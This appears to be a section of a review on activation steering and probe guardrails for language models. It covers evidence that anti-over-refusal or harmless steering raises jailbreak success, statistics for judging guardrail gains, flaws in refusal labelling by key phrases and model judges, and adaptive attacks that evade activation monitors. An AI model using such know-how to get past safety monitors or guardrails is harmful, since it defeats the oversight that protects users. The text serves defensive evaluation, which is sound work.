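Before steering, the model refuses all three requests. After steering, it answers the harmless look-alike, as intended, and still refuses the plainly harmful request because that request started far from the boundary between refusing and answering. The jailbroken request started close to that boundary, so the same steering makes the model comply with it.

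Goyal and Daumé found some evidence for this explanation in the activations. They plotted the layer 20 activations along the two directions of greatest variation, and harmful requests with a jailbreak prefix lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. This pattern fits the results, but a plot of two dimensions out of thousands can't establish the cause.

The way they chose the steering strength probably also helped hide the problem. They selected for continued refusal of plain harmful requests but not for refusal of jailbreaks, so a later test on similar plain requests was likely to go well.

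The added refusal examples gave little protection. DiffMean, LinearProbe and ReFT-r1 lost about as much safety on jailbreaks without them. SSV lost less safety with them on every model, but on three of the four it also became much worse at reducing over-refusal. Within each model, the methods that answered the most look-alikes tended to lose the most safety on jailbreaks.

A similar weakness appeared in a second experiment, without any attack. Goyal and Daumé steered the models to follow a supplied text rather than their own memory when the two disagreed. The models followed updated facts more often and still answered well without a text. But Qwen's accuracy fell from 25% to between 1% and 8% when the text was on the right topic but irrelevant to the question.

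### Harmless goals with the same side effect

Steering can make a model easier to jailbreak even when it isn't aimed at refusal. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built one vector to make models more compliant with harmless requests and another to make them write valid JSON. Both vectors came from harmless data, and both made three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Automated attacks succeeded nearly 99% of the time in some cases, although the attackers could neither see nor control the steering.

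In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) offer a way to predict when steering will make a model easier to jailbreak. They steered six models towards traits such as sycophancy and openness, and the effect on attack success ranged from a 50-point fall to a 57-point rise. In five of the models, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in steering's effect on one kind of jailbreak. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made that jailbreak more successful. Removing the part of a vector along the refusal direction reduced its effect on attack success, which supports a causal link.

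A developer can therefore calculate this similarity before running any attacks. A guardrail that only pushes towards refusal should pass the check easily. The check matters more for methods such as SCANS, which can push a disguised jailbreak away from refusal. Tuning the edit on jailbreaks, as AdaSteer does, may help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the benefit may not extend to new attacks.

### Telling a small gain from noise

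Suppose a guardrail raises the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 94%. The standard error, which measures how much a result would typically vary between samples of prompts, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

for the difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ separate prompts.

| | 100 prompts | 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals without the guardrail | 90 | 450 |
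| Refusals with the guardrail | 94 | 470 |
| Standard error at 90% | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |
| Standard error at 94% | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 95% interval for the gain | −3.5 to 11.5 points | 0.6 to 7.4 points |

With 100 prompts, the gain is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance, and the guardrail might even have made the model slightly worse. With 500, the gain is 2.3 standard errors and the confidence interval excludes zero, but the gain may still be too small to matter.

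The same arithmetic applies to published results. Xiong and colleagues measured refusals on 100 harmless prompts. Compliance steering lowered the refusal rate from 9% to 6% in Llama 2 7B, a drop of less than one standard error, and from 18% to 1% in Gemma 7B, a drop of more than four standard errors.

Running both versions of the model on the same prompts usually gives a more precise comparison, because the developer can count the prompts whose outcome changed. For example, four of 100 prompts might change from an answer to a refusal, and none the other way. This is weak evidence, because if changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight. If 20 of 500 prompts changed, all towards refusal, chance would be a very poor explanation.

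Prompts that share a jailbreak template aren't independent, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If the 2,500 prompts in Goyal and Daumé's jailbreak test were independent, the 55% score for Llama 3.1 8B would have a standard error of 1 point. If each of the 25 jailbreaks worked on either every request or none, the standard error would be 10 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two. The fact that scores dropped for every model and method is therefore more convincing than the exact size of any one drop.

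A perfect score also has a margin of error. If no attack succeeds in 100 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be about 3%.

### Why key phrases and model judges disagree

The calculation above assumes that every answer has the correct label. Researchers usually label answers by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't", or by asking another language model whether the answer is harmful. The two methods measure different things:

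| Answer to a harmful request | Key-phrase search | Accurate judge of harm |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Refusal | Safe |
| "That could hurt someone. Let's discuss safety instead." | No refusal | Safe |
| "I'm sorry you're having trouble. Here are the steps." followed by instructions | Refusal | Harmful |
| Gibberish | No refusal | Safe |

Safety labels and key-phrase measures can give different results even for an empty answer. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, labels three empty answers as safe refusals, but its key-phrase measure doesn't count them as refusals because they contain none of the listed phrases.

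Judges also make errors, often labelling an answer unsafe because its topic is dangerous, even though it gives no dangerous help. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of refusal steering in models that accept audio, people checked 500 answers without seeing the judge's labels. The judge had marked 43 of the 314 safe answers as unsafe and missed three of the 186 unsafe ones. On this sample, the attack success rate is 45% by the judge's labels and 37% by the human labels.

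*SARSteer* concludes that the judge understates how well its defence works. That follows if the judge makes errors at the same rate with and without the defence, which may not be the case. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, the judge agreed with people on 92 of 97 answers, and all five errors overstated attack success. Yet in one random-direction control it reported a success rate of 32.3%, far above the human figure. A developer should check some answers by hand from every condition, not only the one with the guardrail.

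Partly harmful answers are especially hard to label. When two people reviewed 240 answers for *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), they marked 108 as ambiguous or partial. GPT-4o agreed with them on only 103 of the other 132, although the sample deliberately included many answers on which judges disagreed. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also found only moderate agreement between judges, and it reports results from several judges.

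*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends correcting success rates for the judge's precision. If a judge marks 60 of 200 attacks as successful and people confirm 80% of those 60, the corrected success rate is 24% instead of 30%. This correction doesn't account for harmful answers the judge missed, so the manual check should include answers it marked as safe.

### Attackers who know the defence

Attackers have evaded activation monitors by adapting their attacks to them. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes had little effect on such adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that these attacks may be impossible to stop. They suggest using probes alongside measures that act on users, not only on single prompts. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), which presents a detector for groups of cooperating agents, also leaves adaptive attacks as an open problem.

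*Steering Beyond the Support* reports that its steering still substantially reduced the success of an attack optimised against the steered model. A result against one such attack doesn't show that the steering would resist others, and the prompt-injection edit described earlier gave no protection against adaptive attacks.

Test results are more useful when they include what the attacker knew and how many attempts the attacker made. The success rate for single attempts can understate the risk, because an attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

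Monitoring after release may not reveal such attacks. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests an alarm for changes in the inputs reaching a safety classifier. The alarm detected 87% of the shifts in the main experiment and 17 of 20 streams of real jailbreak prompts. In tests with attacks that had already fooled the classifier, the alarm missed 38 of 40. The study used separate classifiers, not probes, but the result is a reason not to treat the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety.

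### Access, delay, updates and model size

Only someone who can run code inside the model can read or edit its activations. As Goyal and Daumé note, customers of a closed model can't use steering and have to rely on prompting. These customers could also run a separate open model as a detector, as TACIT does.

The added delay depends on the defence. Adding one vector takes very little computation, while the interventional detectors described earlier needed seconds per request. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every exchange with a second language model of similar capability could double the cost of the service. A developer should measure delay on the longest prompts the service accepts and with all safeguards running, because a fast probe may pass some requests to a slower model.

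The guardrail needs recalibrating after each model update, because new weights can change what a direction measures and which prompts cross a threshold. Suppose a detector raises an alarm above a score of 3 and harmless prompts average 1. If an update raises that average to 2.5, many more harmless prompts will cross the threshold, even with the same prompts and detector. An update can also alter a steering vector's effect, and the best layer to use may change.

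Recalibration may not need much data. The detector in *When Agents Go Rogue* became less accurate in a new domain but recovered after the researchers re-estimated its average for normal behaviour using 50 to 100 harmless runs. That experiment changed the task and not the model, so recalibrating after a model update could require more work. The developer would also have to repeat the jailbreak and over-refusal tests, since harmless runs can't show whether the guardrail still stops attacks.

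Most of the evidence on steering comes from small open models. Goyal and Daumé tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, limited by computing power, and Yang and colleagues went up to 9 billion. Li and colleagues went up to 32 billion. In Qwen2.5 3B, they found that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on jailbreaks. At larger sizes, according to their fitted lines, a vector with a similarity of −0.1 would raise attack success more than a vector at right angles to refusal, by about 13 points per unit of steering strength at 7 billion parameters and 19 points at 32 billion. A developer who tested steering only on the smallest model would have missed this risk.

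On frontier models, the evidence for detection is stronger than the evidence for steering, since Google DeepMind and Anthropic tested probes on Gemini and Claude. Those results don't show that steering works, because steering changes the model's answers. A developer who wants to steer a frontier model therefore has to run all six tests on that model.
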